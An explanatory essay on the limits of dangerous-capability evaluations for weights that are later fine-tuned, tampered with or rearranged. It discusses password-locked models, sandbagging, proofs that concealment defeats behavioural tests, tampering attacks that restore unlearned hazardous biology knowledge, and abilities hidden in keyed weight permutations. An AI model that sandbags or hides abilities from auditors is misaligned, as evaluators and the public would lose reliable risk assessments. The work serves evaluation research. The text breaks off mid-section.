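# Can dangerous-capability evaluations limit what a model's weights could do once rearranged or edited?

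## What capability evaluations measure

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which specifies how a computer combines the weights with an input to produce an output. Two models with the same architecture differ only in their weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model. During training, a program adjusts the weights a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next.

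Before releasing a new model, the leading developers test whether it could help somebody do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. They use the results of these tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections. Developers usually test the weights without altering them, but anyone with a copy can change them, and the changed model may do things that the tested one did not. It is harder to determine how far testing can set an upper limit on what altered versions could do than to measure how well the released model scores.

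### Prompts, further training and release

The simplest way to get a model to do something is to write a prompt, which is the text the model takes as input. A prompt may contain instructions, worked examples or a request to reason in steps. Surrounding software can also let the model search the web or run code, and neither prompting nor this software changes the weights.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training on a narrower body of material. There are two main kinds. In fine-tuning by demonstrations, the trainer collects prompts paired with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a person or program grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Demonstrations require someone who can produce good answers, while reinforcement learning can work as long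 as the grader can recognise them and the model sometimes produces one. Evaluators call this sort of work elicitation when it aims to get a model's best performance on a task.

How a developer releases a model determines what outsiders can do with it. Many companies keep the weights on their own computers and sell access through a service, so they can filter users' prompts, watch for misuse, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. An open-weight release puts the weights online for anyone to download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can then switch off any filter outside the model and alter the weights as they please, and that nobody can recall the copies. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company went back to the previous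 version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a month.

A weight-level transformation is any change to a model's weights after training. The most familiar example is fine-tuning, but others include compressing the weights, adding random noise, editing a few by hand, and rearranging them according to a secret key. Rearranging them can turn the same numbers into a different model.

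### How a low score enters a release decision

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), for example, uses two thresholds to assess biological risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain, and then use, a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon of this kind.

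Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On a virology exam with images it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that would get past gene-synthesis companies' screening, meeting all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Biologists who tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with its help gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic therefore treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but concluded that it fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

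Those findings shaped the release. The public got the model as Claude Fable 5.1, with safeguards that block risky biology requests, and vetted organisations got it as Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards. The two versions have identical weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November.

A determination like this is a judgement drawn from many results, some of them ratings by small panels. An outside review by MCNAIR noted how much the CB-2 finding depends on human-intensive tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the company that version 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he asked what higher number would have crossed it. The question is fair, because a low score can support a release only if someone has said what a high score would be.

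OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly bars deployment of a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. In August 2026 The Next Web reported that OpenAI had held back its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model reached the higher "Critical" level, but had released GPT-5.6-Cyber because it found that this model did not reach that level. Finding that a model does not reach a level means claiming that it lacks an ability, and that claim needs more support than a failure to observe the ability.

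### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding an ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it, which everyday talk of what a model "can do" runs together. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For translating single French words into English, a prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations.

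A capability is hidden from a person or organisation if some prompt brings it out but they do not know which prompt. The same capability can therefore be hidden from one party but not from another. For example, an engineer who trains a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password (a password-locked model) knows how to get the good performance, but an auditor without the password does not.

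The definition concerns prompts, which is a limitation for open weights. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit and that anyone with the weights could then exploit. To cover those, the definition would have to include reasonable transformations as well as reasonable prompts. Deciding which transformations are reasonable is difficult, since a transformation can add far more information to a model than a dictionary can.

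### Why a model might score low

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, which is the simplest explanation, or that the test failed to elicit it because the prompts were poor, tools were missing or fine-tuning was too short. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by the evaluation organisation METR on certain agentic tasks, in which changing the elicitation method made a much larger difference than changing the model version.

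Refusals often cause this kind of failure. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a weapons test even if it has the relevant knowledge. Anthropic therefore ran several of its biology tests for Mythos 5.1 on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which had not been trained to refuse. That snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic judged that this did not change its conclusions.

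The remaining possibility is concealment. A developer might hide an ability from auditors, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions. The model itself might also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately scores below its ability. More effort tends to fix poor elicitation, but whoever conceals an ability can anticipate that effort and prepare for it.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that behavioural tests can establish a minimum for what a model can discriminate but, without the model's cooperation, never a maximum. The paper describes an agent by which inputs it can tell apart. If a model can make every distinction its evaluator can, and others too, it can ignore the extra ones and reply exactly as a weaker model would. No further questioning would then let the evaluator tell the two models apart. A model can't fake a distinction that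 the evaluator can make and it can't, because it must give both inputs the same reply. The proof assumes perfect imitation. It allows the model any reply that its perceptions could determine and leaves open whether a real network could compute that reply. Real concealment may well be imperfect, which can leave traces.

### From a score to an upper limit

The discussion so far concerns a single, fixed set of weights. Mahran notes that if the agent is the bare model, fine-tuning it produces a different agent. Questions about altered weights therefore add a second source of uncertainty.

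Fix a test procedure, including the questions, prompts, tools and grading. Write θ for the full list of weights in order, and s(θ) for the score, between 0 and 1, that a model with those weights gets under the procedure. A transformation T turns θ into new weights T(θ). Let 𝒯 be the set of transformations that somebody is worried about, including the trivial one that changes nothing. Testing the public configuration, which is the weights in the arrangement in which the developer releases and normally runs them, gives one number, s(θ). An upper limit is a claim about all of 𝒯 at once:

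s(T(θ)) ≤ c for every T in 𝒯.

Put differently, the highest score reachable within 𝒯 (call it M) is at most c.

Suppose an evaluator tries k of the transformations and the best score among them is m. M is the maximum over a set that includes those k, so it is at least m. But the k results give no upper bound on M below 1 as long as one transformation remains untested, because its score could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Testing more transformations can raise m but never lower it. Asking more questions in each test reduces the sampling error in the scores already measured but gives no information about the untested transformations.

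The exception is a set small enough to test in full, but few interesting sets are that small. Twenty different weights can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Prompts are also too numerous to test in full. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) observe in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more strings of twenty tokens (the word fragments that models read) than particles in the known universe.

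Random sampling gives a weaker guarantee. If an evaluator draws 1,000 transformations at random from 𝒯 and none scores above c, then with 95 per cent confidence fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the transformations in 𝒯 score above c. This is reassuring only if attackers also choose at random. An attacker who knows the one arrangement that works will use it, and the 0.3 per cent bound does not rule out a single such arrangement among 10¹⁸.

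To get an upper limit from m, the evaluator must also assume that no untested transformation in 𝒯 scores more than m + ε, where ε is a stated margin. Under this coverage assumption, M is at most m + ε. The scores below are invented, and the last two columns describe two models the evaluator could be facing.

| Transformation | Measured score | True score, model A | True score, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
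| None (weights as released) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Compression | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Short fine-tuning on biology papers | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Rearrangement with a secret key | not tested | 0.30 | 0.78 |

Here m is 0.41. With a margin of 0.05, the evaluator claims an upper limit of 0.46, so the model passes if the developer's threshold is 0.50. The claim is true for model A but wrong by 0.32 for model B, even though every measurement was correct and the evaluator saw the same three numbers in both cases.

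Che and colleagues took an open-weight model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that scored 0.70 on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, and trained it to lose that knowledge. One method, representation rerouting, lowered the score to 0.26, about what guessing would give. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised it only to 0.28, but the best of six attacks on the weights or internal activations raised it to 0.66. An evaluator who tested only with prompts and added a margin of 0.05 would have reported an upper limit of 0.33, half the score that tampering reached. The researchers knew the model had once had the knowledge because they had suppressed it themselves, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary models have hidden knowledge like this.

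The choice of 𝒯 matters as much as the margin. If 𝒯 includes every possible change, it includes overwriting all the weights with those of a stronger model of the same architecture, so M no longer depends on θ. Anyone claiming a useful upper limit has to specify a narrower set and justify it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that elicitation bounds risk only under strong assumptions, and recommends that providers publish capability results as lower bounds and disclose the testing conditions.

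OpenAI used such a defence when it released gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the fine-tuned model still scored below OpenAI's o3 overall, which was itself under the "High" threshold, and this contributed to the decision to release the weights. OpenAI stressed that it had used its own "field-leading" training software. The argument relies implicitly on a coverage assumption, that if the company with the best tools could not push the model over the threshold, others presumably cannot. This is reasonable for attackers who fine-tune with less skill and computing power than OpenAI has, but applying it to other kinds of transformation requires further argument.

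## Hiding a second model in the same weights

Fine-tuning, which OpenAI tested on gpt-oss, changes the values of the weights, whereas a rearrangement changes only their positions.

A single unit with four weights is enough to show how this can produce a different model. Its input is an image of four pixels, two above two. To get the output, multiply each pixel's brightness by its own weight and add up the results. Suppose the weights are 1, 1, −1, −1, in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. The output is then the brightness of the top row minus that of the bottom row. For an image with brightness values 5, 1, 4, 2 it is

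(1 × 5) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × 4) + (−1 × 2) = 0,

so the two rows are equally bright. Now let the second and third weights change places. The weights become 1, −1, 1, −1, and the output for the same image is

(1 × 5) + (−1 × 1) + (1 × 4) + (−1 × 2) = 6.

The unit now subtracts the right column from the left, and the left column is brighter by 6. The key is the instruction to swap the second and third weights. Someone without the key could test the original arrangement on thousands of images and correctly conclude that the unit compares top with bottom.

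The example works because these four numbers happen to suit both jobs. A real network has millions or billions of weights, and weights trained for one arrangement will almost never do anything useful in a random one, so anyone who wants two models from the same weights has to train for both.

### One network, two tasks

Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, showed how to hide one image classifier in the weights of another. They imagined an industrial spy who hides a company's secret network inside a harmless-looking one and publishes it, so that an accomplice with the key can extract the secret network.

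If w is the list of weights in one layer and π is a permutation, which assigns each weight a new place, then π(w) is the same list in the new order. The secret network is the public one with the weights in each layer shuffled by that layer's own permutation. A program can generate the permutations from a short seed, so the key does not have to list every position. Guo and colleagues note that a password short enough to memorise would be enough.

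Training minimises the sum of two errors:

L(w) = P(w) + Q(π(w)).

Here P(w) is the average error of the public network on a batch of images from the public task, and Q(π(w)) is the average error of the shuffled network on a batch from the secret task. Each weight has one position in the public network and usually a different one in the secret network. Training computes a correction to the weight for each position and applies both. Over many steps, the weights settle on values that work in both arrangements.

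Guo and colleagues tried this on ResNet50, a standard image classifier with about 25.6 million weights. The four tasks were sorting small photographs into 10 classes (CIFAR10), sorting them into 100 classes (CIFAR100), recognising house numbers (SVHN) and recognising German traffic signs (GTSRB). The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Tasks trained in one network | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | SVHN | GTSRB |
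|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task alone | 94.45 | 75.14 | 97.94 | 97.61 |
| CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 | 94.33 | 75.15 | – | – |
| All four | 93.83 | 74.89 | 97.73 | 97.52 |

Adding a second task barely reduced accuracy, and even with four tasks in one set of weights, each lost less than one percentage point. The tasks shared almost all parameters in these runs, but the network kept separate normalisation parameters for each key. With a kind of normalisation that doesn't need separate parameters, the two CIFAR tasks scored 92.84 and 69.57, against 93.35 and 68.22 for networks trained on one task.

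Guo and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity: the network has more weights than either task needs. Their other results fit that explanation. When they trained ten differently keyed networks in one ResNet50, all on the same task, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CIFAR10 and 2.9 on CIFAR100. The smaller ResNet18 lost more. It was not obvious that the method would carry over to large language models, which are much bigger but also have far more to learn.

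### Access tiers in a language model

In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea for a legitimate purpose. They wanted to publish a model's weights while reserving some of its abilities for authorised users.

A company that keeps its weights private can do this with software around the model, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, a less capable model answers many of the biology and cybersecurity queries sent to Fable. Anyone running published weights could leave that software out.

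El Feghali and colleagues call their design a Tiered Language Model. How its weights are arranged determines how the model behaves. Anyone can download the weights and run them in the public configuration. An authorised user also receives a key, which rearranges about 5 per cent of the weights, called the tier parameters, into the keyed configuration. Since the key consists entirely of swaps, applying it a second time undoes it. The model card for McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, a small research version, describes a file of weights in the public configuration and a separate key file that switches the model exactly between the two configurations.

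The swaps move whole components, not single weights. A language model of this type is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and a much larger number of neurons. A neuron computes a result from the signal passing through its layer using one set of weights, and adds it back using another. In a Tiered Language Model, every swap is between different layers, so each swapped neuron or head works on a signal from another stage of the computation. Swapping two complete neurons within a layer would not change the model's output, because the layer adds up its neurons' results and the order of a sum doesn't matter. The key for the model with 180 million parameters (weights) swaps 2 pairs of heads and 878 pairs of neurons, and the key for the 650-million-parameter model swaps 5 pairs of heads and 2,742 pairs of neurons.

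### How training separates the two configurations

Training has two stages. In the first, El Feghali and colleagues generate a random key and train both configurations from scratch on public English web text. As before, θ stands for all the weights in their public order. Write K(θ) for the same weights after the swaps, and E for a model's average error in predicting the next token of public text. (The error on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a confident correct prediction has an error near zero.) The tier parameters and the remaining weights follow different rules:

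- tier parameters: reduce E(K(θ))
- all other weights: reduce ½ E(θ) + ½ E(K(θ))

Training adjusts the tier parameters only to improve the keyed configuration, while it adjusts the other 95 per cent of the weights to improve both configurations equally. El Feghali and colleagues call this asymmetric joint pretraining. The public configuration also contains the tier parameters, in their original places, but training never adjusts them to improve that configuration. Its error can fall only through changes to the other weights, so it comes to depend less on the tier parameters, and later changes to them should disturb it less.

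At the end of this stage both configurations are ordinary English language models and neither has a private ability. The second stage, private fine-tuning, adds one. El Feghali and colleagues freeze the other 95 per cent of the weights and train only the tier parameters, to reduce

F(θ) = A(K(θ)) + β D(θ).

The term A(K(θ)) is the keyed configuration's error on the private data, such as Spanish text. D(θ) is a penalty for changing the public configuration's behaviour, and β, which they set to 0.1, fixes how much the penalty counts. (They also add a small term that discourages very large changes to the tier parameters.)

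To compute the penalty, they keep a copy of the public model from before the private fine-tuning. They give the copy and the current public model the same public text and compare the probabilities that the two assign to each possible next token. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(t) × log( p(t) / q(t) ).

The sum runs over all possible next tokens t, where p(t) is the old model's probability for that token and q(t) is the current model's. If the two models agree on every token, every logarithm is zero, and so is the sum. Suppose the old model gave one word a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and the current model gives each 0.5. The divergence is then 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4), or about 0.19. D(θ) is the average divergence over public text. In trials with different settings of β, the keyed configuration learned more Spanish under a weaker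 penalty, but its behaviour on public text drifted further from what it had been.

The penalty uses only public text, so it keeps the public configuration from changing on English but does not penalise it for getting better at Spanish. The experiments therefore had to test whether some of the private ability would leak into the public configuration.

### What the keyed configuration learned

El Feghali and colleagues tested three abilities of quite different kinds.

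To test a new language, the researchers trained the 650-million-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. The keyed configuration's error on Spanish fell steadily while its error on English stayed level. The public configuration did not improve at Spanish or get worse at English. Given the prompt "La capital de España es" ("The capital of Spain is"), the public configuration produced broken repetitions of the prompt and the word "español". The keyed configuration continued in grammatical Spanish that the capital is one of the cities of the province of Madrid. This answer is fluent but unimpressive, and it gives an idea of what a model of this size can do.

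El Feghali and colleagues used Alpaca, a collection of instructions with good answers, to teach the same model to follow instructions. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the responses on AlpacaEval, a standard set of requests. Within 500 training steps, the keyed configuration's win rate rose from about 50 per cent to above 85 per cent, while the public configuration's fell to about 15 per cent. A win rate depends on the opponent, which they do not name. A start near 50 and final figures that add up to about 100 are what one would expect if the judge compared the two configurations with each other. In that case, the fall to 15 per cent would mean that the keyed configuration had overtaken the public one, not that the public one had got worse. The public configuration's nearly constant error on English text also suggests that it had not got worse.

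The third test gave the clearest result. The researchers invented 400 people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary, and trained the 180-million-parameter model on short biographies of them. They gave the model three facts about a person and asked for the fourth. Only exact matches counted, and the salaries were not round numbers, so lucky guesses were unlikely. The keyed configuration recalled the facts about all 400 people, while the public configuration scored 0 per cent throughout training.

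A model can also have more than one hidden tier. El Feghali and colleagues trained a 180-million-parameter model with three keys, each covering a different 5 per cent of the weights, and taught it German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. A user with the second key also gets the first, and so has both German and Turkish, while a user with all three keys has Spanish as well. The researchers penalised changes to the tiers already trained so that later training would not erase earlier languages. The public configuration's error on English varied by less than 0.005 throughout, compared with a difference of 0.34 between the 180-million and 650-million-parameter models.

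### The price of a second tier

El Feghali and colleagues ran both configurations at every training step for their main models, which roughly doubled the computation needed for pretraining. The extra computation turned out to be largely avoidable. In a series of runs with the smaller model, they ran the keyed configuration less often. When they ran it once every twenty steps, which adds about 5 per cent to the computation, it performed nearly as well as when they ran it at every step. Running it less often also made little difference to how well it later learned Spanish.

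The method also reduces quality slightly. The public configuration of the 180-million-parameter model needed about 6 per cent more training steps than an ordinary model of the same design to reach the same error. Private fine-tuning took much less time than pretraining. Pretraining the larger model took about three and a half days on eight H100 processors, while the Spanish training took about ten hours and the instruction training an hour and a half.

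The keys themselves are small. To work out how small, El Feghali and colleagues counted the possible keys. If there are N components of one kind and a key makes k swaps, the number of different keys is

M = N! / ( (N − 2k)! × 2ᵏ × k! ).

This is the number of ways to choose 2k components and pair them off. With four components and one swap, it is 24 / (2 × 2 × 1) = 6. Identifying one key among M takes log₂ M bits. Adding the figures for heads and neurons gives 5.85 KiB, about 6,000 bytes, for the 180-million-parameter model and 12.71 KiB for the larger one. The estimate for a model with 100 billion parameters is 266 KiB, which is smaller than many photographs.

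These are theoretical sizes for the most compact encoding, and the files used in practice are larger. But a key generated from a seed, as in the 2020 scheme, would need no more space than the seed.

The usual alternative is an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that a user adds to a model. El Feghali and colleagues found that an adapter with 1 per cent as many weights as the 180-million-parameter model learned Spanish about as well as the keyed configuration did. That adapter takes up 3 MiB, 560 times as much as the key. This suggests that the hidden tier held roughly as much Spanish as a small adapter could have added.

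### Why a random key does not unlock an ordinary model

Randomly swapping weights damaged a model that had not been prepared to hold a second one. El Feghali and colleagues applied random swaps of the same kind to Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. With 5 per cent of the weights affected, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, fell from 74.7 to 50.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent because each question has four options, so the swaps removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. Larger permutations did more damage.

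The result was a damaged Qwen rather than a second model. Each layer of a trained network needs information from earlier layers in a particular form. A neuron moved to another layer receives a signal it was not trained to process and adds its output where later layers don't use it.

To test whether training could repair the damage, El Feghali and colleagues applied a key to an ordinary 180-million-parameter model and, with the key in place, trained the affected weights on 2 billion tokens of Spanish. Before this training, the rearranged model's error on English was above 5, about as bad as choosing at random among 150 equally likely tokens. A tiered model of the same size had an error of 3.13 in its keyed configuration after pretraining, equivalent to choosing among about 23. The ordinary model improved somewhat during training but remained clearly worse than the tiered model in either configuration.

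Developers therefore have to plan a hidden tier of this kind from the start of pretraining. Someone who downloads a finished model can't add one by inventing a key. Much longer training with the key in place might eventually produce a good second model, but that would presumably mean repeating much of the pretraining. These results concern random keys. Guo and colleagues instead calculated a permutation to fit a second, separately trained network, and this made an ordinary image classifier perform another task.

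### What a test of the public configuration would have found

An evaluator who tested only the public configurations would have missed all three abilities and reported that the model could not write Spanish, was poor at following instructions and knew nothing about the 400 people. In the notation used for upper limits, the biography test gives s(θ) = 0 and s(K(θ)) = 1, the largest gap the scale allows. A coverage assumption that included this key would therefore be true only with a margin of 1, which is too large for the upper limit to exclude any score.

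Yet the low scores would have been correct, because the public configuration could not do these things. Weak prompts, refusals and sandbagging were not the cause. A password-locked model shows its ability when given the password, but no known prompt gets the biographies out of the public configuration. Even fine-tuning it on half of them did not bring out the other half. The ability appears when the weights are rearranged, a case that Greenblatt and colleagues' prompt-based definition does not cover.

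Anyone who has the key can easily test the keyed configuration. Applying the key to the 650-million-parameter model takes less than two milliseconds, and the evaluator can then rerun the same questions. An evaluator without the key may not know that a second configuration exists, although private fine-tuning leaves some statistical traces in the weights.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to dangerous abilities in large models. The bigger of the two main models has 650 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of gpt-oss-120b. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that in larger models the configurations might interfere with each other differently or leak in new ways. Guo and colleagues measured a smaller loss of accuracy in the larger network, which suggests that size helps, but their networks were image classifiers.

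A more serious limit is that El Feghali and colleagues tested stand-ins for dangerous abilities, because models this small have none worth measuring. Spanish is easy to separate from English, and invented biographies are easy to separate from everything else a model learns. The biography result therefore proves that complete separation is possible for the kind of knowledge that is easiest to separate. Skill at designing a pathogen is harder to separate from biology, because it draws on general knowledge and reasoning that a useful public model would also need. Nobody has shown that 5 per cent of the weights could hold the dangerous part of such a skill while the public configuration kept the rest.

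Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested another design on more realistic material in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, each with a large core and a small removable module for each restricted subject. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or proprietary code. When a batch of training text is about virology, training always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time, so knowledge of virology collects mostly in the module, and removing the module removes most of the ability. With a module removed, a model did about as well on the restricted subject as one that had never trained on it, and the gap between such models and ordinary ones widened with model size.

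Even there, the separation was only partial. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues removed one topic from a model and found that it still predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model does after 61 per cent of its training. A model that had never seen the topic reached 65 per cent. Predicting a story depends in large part on general English, which cannot be confined to one module. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, but did not test whether anyone could use them to do harm.

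If a developer deletes the virology module before publishing the weights, they contain no second configuration for a key to restore. An evaluator still has to estimate how much of the ability further training would bring back. After fine-tuning on about 500,000 tokens from a removed subject, the models gained about as little ability in it as models that had never trained on it before. Roland and colleagues expect, though, that an attacker with far more data or computing power would gain part of the ability in either case.

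## Revealing an ability versus supplying it

If an ability counts as reachable whenever some change to the weights would produce it, then every ability that a model of a given size could have is reachable from every model of that size. This is true even of a model with random weights, because anyone can overwrite its weights with those of a better model.

Allowing only rearrangements doesn't ensure that a change to the weights reveals an ability rather than supplying it. Reordering a model's weights almost never produces another given set of weights exactly, but a network doesn't need exact values, and Guo and colleagues found that a rearrangement can come close enough.

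### A permutation calculated from the answer

For this experiment, Guo and colleagues took two ordinary networks of the same design, one trained only on CIFAR100 and the other only on CIFAR10. They then calculated the permutation of the first network's weights that would bring it closest to the second.

Suppose one layer of the first network has the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.05 and −0.40, and the same layer of the second has −0.10, 0.30, −0.38 and 0.07. Moving the first layer's largest weight to the position of the second's largest, and so on down the ranking, gives −0.12, 0.31, −0.40 and 0.05. The values are unchanged, and each is now within 0.02 of the second layer's weight in the same position. A real layer has thousands of weights or more, so a close match is usually available.

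The rearranged CIFAR100 network classified 90.6 per cent of the CIFAR10 test images correctly, compared with 93.35 per cent for a network trained on CIFAR10 directly. The choice of starting network hardly mattered. One trained on house numbers reached 91.46 per cent after rearrangement, and one trained on German traffic signs reached 89.51 per cent.

The ability to recognise frogs and lorries came from the permutation, which Guo and colleagues had calculated from a network that could already recognise them. The traffic-sign network supplied numbers with roughly the right spread, and random numbers with the same spread would presumably have worked about as well. It would therefore be odd to conclude that the traffic-sign network had been able to recognise frogs and lorries all along.

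The order of a layer's weights can hold a lot of information. One layer of ResNet50 has 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 36,864 weights, which can be arranged in about 10¹⁵²³³⁶ orders. Specifying one of them takes about 506,000 bits, or nearly 14 bits per weight, while writing a weight between −1 and 1 to two decimal places takes fewer than 8 bits. The permutation of a layer can therefore describe another layer about as well as a list of that layer's rounded weights would.

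### Size and length of the edit

Prompts raise the same difficulty, since they can also either reveal an ability or supply it. The matched permutation is like Greenblatt and colleagues' prompt with a French–English dictionary in it, which supplies the ability. The random key of a Tiered Language Model is more like a password that unlocks an ability the model already has. A useful criterion has to distinguish these two cases.

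One possible way to tell revealing an ability from supplying it is by the size of the edit, assuming that a small change can only bring out what is already there. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, gave early evidence for this assumption. In one set-up, they built a small model that counted one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. The difference between the two counts was the same in every training string, so the model could get every example right by keeping its old count and adding a constant. They called such an addition a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, often restored the original ability.

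But the size of an edit depends on how one measures it. A key moves 5 per cent of the weights, often putting very different values in their old positions, while fine-tuning may change every weight by a tiny amount. A small edit can also supply a small amount of new information, such as one person's salary.

Jain and colleagues also proposed a criterion that doesn't depend on the edit. A model possesses an ability if a linear readout (a weighted sum of the signals at some layer) gives the correct answer for every input in a stated range. This criterion detects abilities that never reach the output. However, somebody has to fit the readout, usually to known answers, so the readout may supply part of the ability. The criterion also applies to a network in the configuration being run. In the public configuration of a tiered model, the swapped neurons process the wrong signals, so a private fact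 may not be readable from any layer.

An edit's length in bits is a more reliable measure of how much it supplies. If the program that applies edits is fixed, an edit that takes b bits to write down can add at most b bits of information. For example, trying 300 random edits and keeping the best adds about 8 bits, since log₂ 300 is 8.2. If an ability takes much more information than the edit can add, the rest must already have been in the weights.

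A short edit suggests that the ability was already in the weights, but a long edit doesn't show that the ability was missing, because the edit may contain nothing relevant. The edit's length must also include whatever the edit refers to. For example, "Copy the weights of the CIFAR10 network" is a short instruction, but those weights must be counted too because no one can follow it without them.

### Locating the 400 biographies

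The invented biographies that El Feghali and colleagues hid behind a key are a good test case, because it is possible to work out how much information they contain. The researchers drew ages independently. They used each profession, hobby and salary only once, taking the professions and hobbies from lists of slightly more than 400 entries. With exactly 400 entries in each list, the figures are:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits for 400 people |
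|---|---|---|
| Age | 64 (22 to 85) | 400 × 6 = 2,400 |
| Profession | 400, each used once | log₂(400!) ≈ 2,886 |
| Hobby | 400, each used once | log₂(400!) ≈ 2,886 |
| Salary | 400,001 whole-dollar amounts ($25,000 to $425,000) | ≈ 7,444 |

The total is about 15,600 bits, or 1.9 KiB. The names don't count, because the questions include them.

The key for this model takes 5.85 KiB, three times as much. Somebody who knew the biographies could therefore have encoded all of them in the choice of swaps, and a small program could have decoded them without using the weights. Comparing the lengths doesn't show whether the facts are in the key or in the weights.

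The way El Feghali and colleagues made the key does show it. They drew it at random, before the biographies entered the training. Write F for the facts, K for the key and θ for the weights, and let I(F; K) be the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing K saves in describing F. The keyed configuration recalls everything, so the weights and the key together account for all 15,600 bits. That total splits into two parts:

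I(F; θ, K) = I(F; K) + I(F; θ | K).

The first part is the information the key alone gives about the facts, and the second is the information the weights add for someone who has the key. The key is independent of the facts, so the first part is zero and all 15,600 bits come from the weights.

The larger model provides a practical check. It was privately fine-tuned in three separate runs, each starting from the same pretrained model. Its key brought out Spanish after one run, Portuguese after another, and the ability to follow instructions after the third. The key was the same every time, so the differences must have come from the weights.

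If El Feghali and colleagues had generated the swaps from a 256-bit seed, as in Guo and colleagues' scheme, length would have settled the question, because 256 bits cannot hold 15,600 bits. The same swaps can therefore pass or fail the length test depending on how they are written down. The test needs the shortest description, and no general method exists for finding it.

One objection to saying that the facts are "in" the weights comes from cryptography. In a one-time pad, the sender combines a message with a random key of the same length, and neither the key nor the result gives any information about the message without the other. If the key is longer than the facts, the same relation could in principle hold between the key and the weights. It probably doesn't here, because most wrong keys would leave a damaged model, while the right one leaves a fluent one. Someone with unlimited computing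 power could therefore try every key, recognise the right one and ask the model for the salaries.

If an edit was chosen independently of the task, that is good evidence that it reveals an ability rather than supplying it. But requiring this independence would be a mistake, because people usually choose edits with the task in mind, as they always do in fine-tuning.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, found an edit that was chosen entirely for its task and yet was far too short to contain the ability. They wanted to know how few numbers they could train and still improve a model at mathematics. For each weight matrix W, they computed

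W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which every matrix in the model can share. With thirteen numbers at 16 bits each, the whole edit takes 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The edit changes weights throughout the model, so it would be enormous if measured by the number of weights altered.

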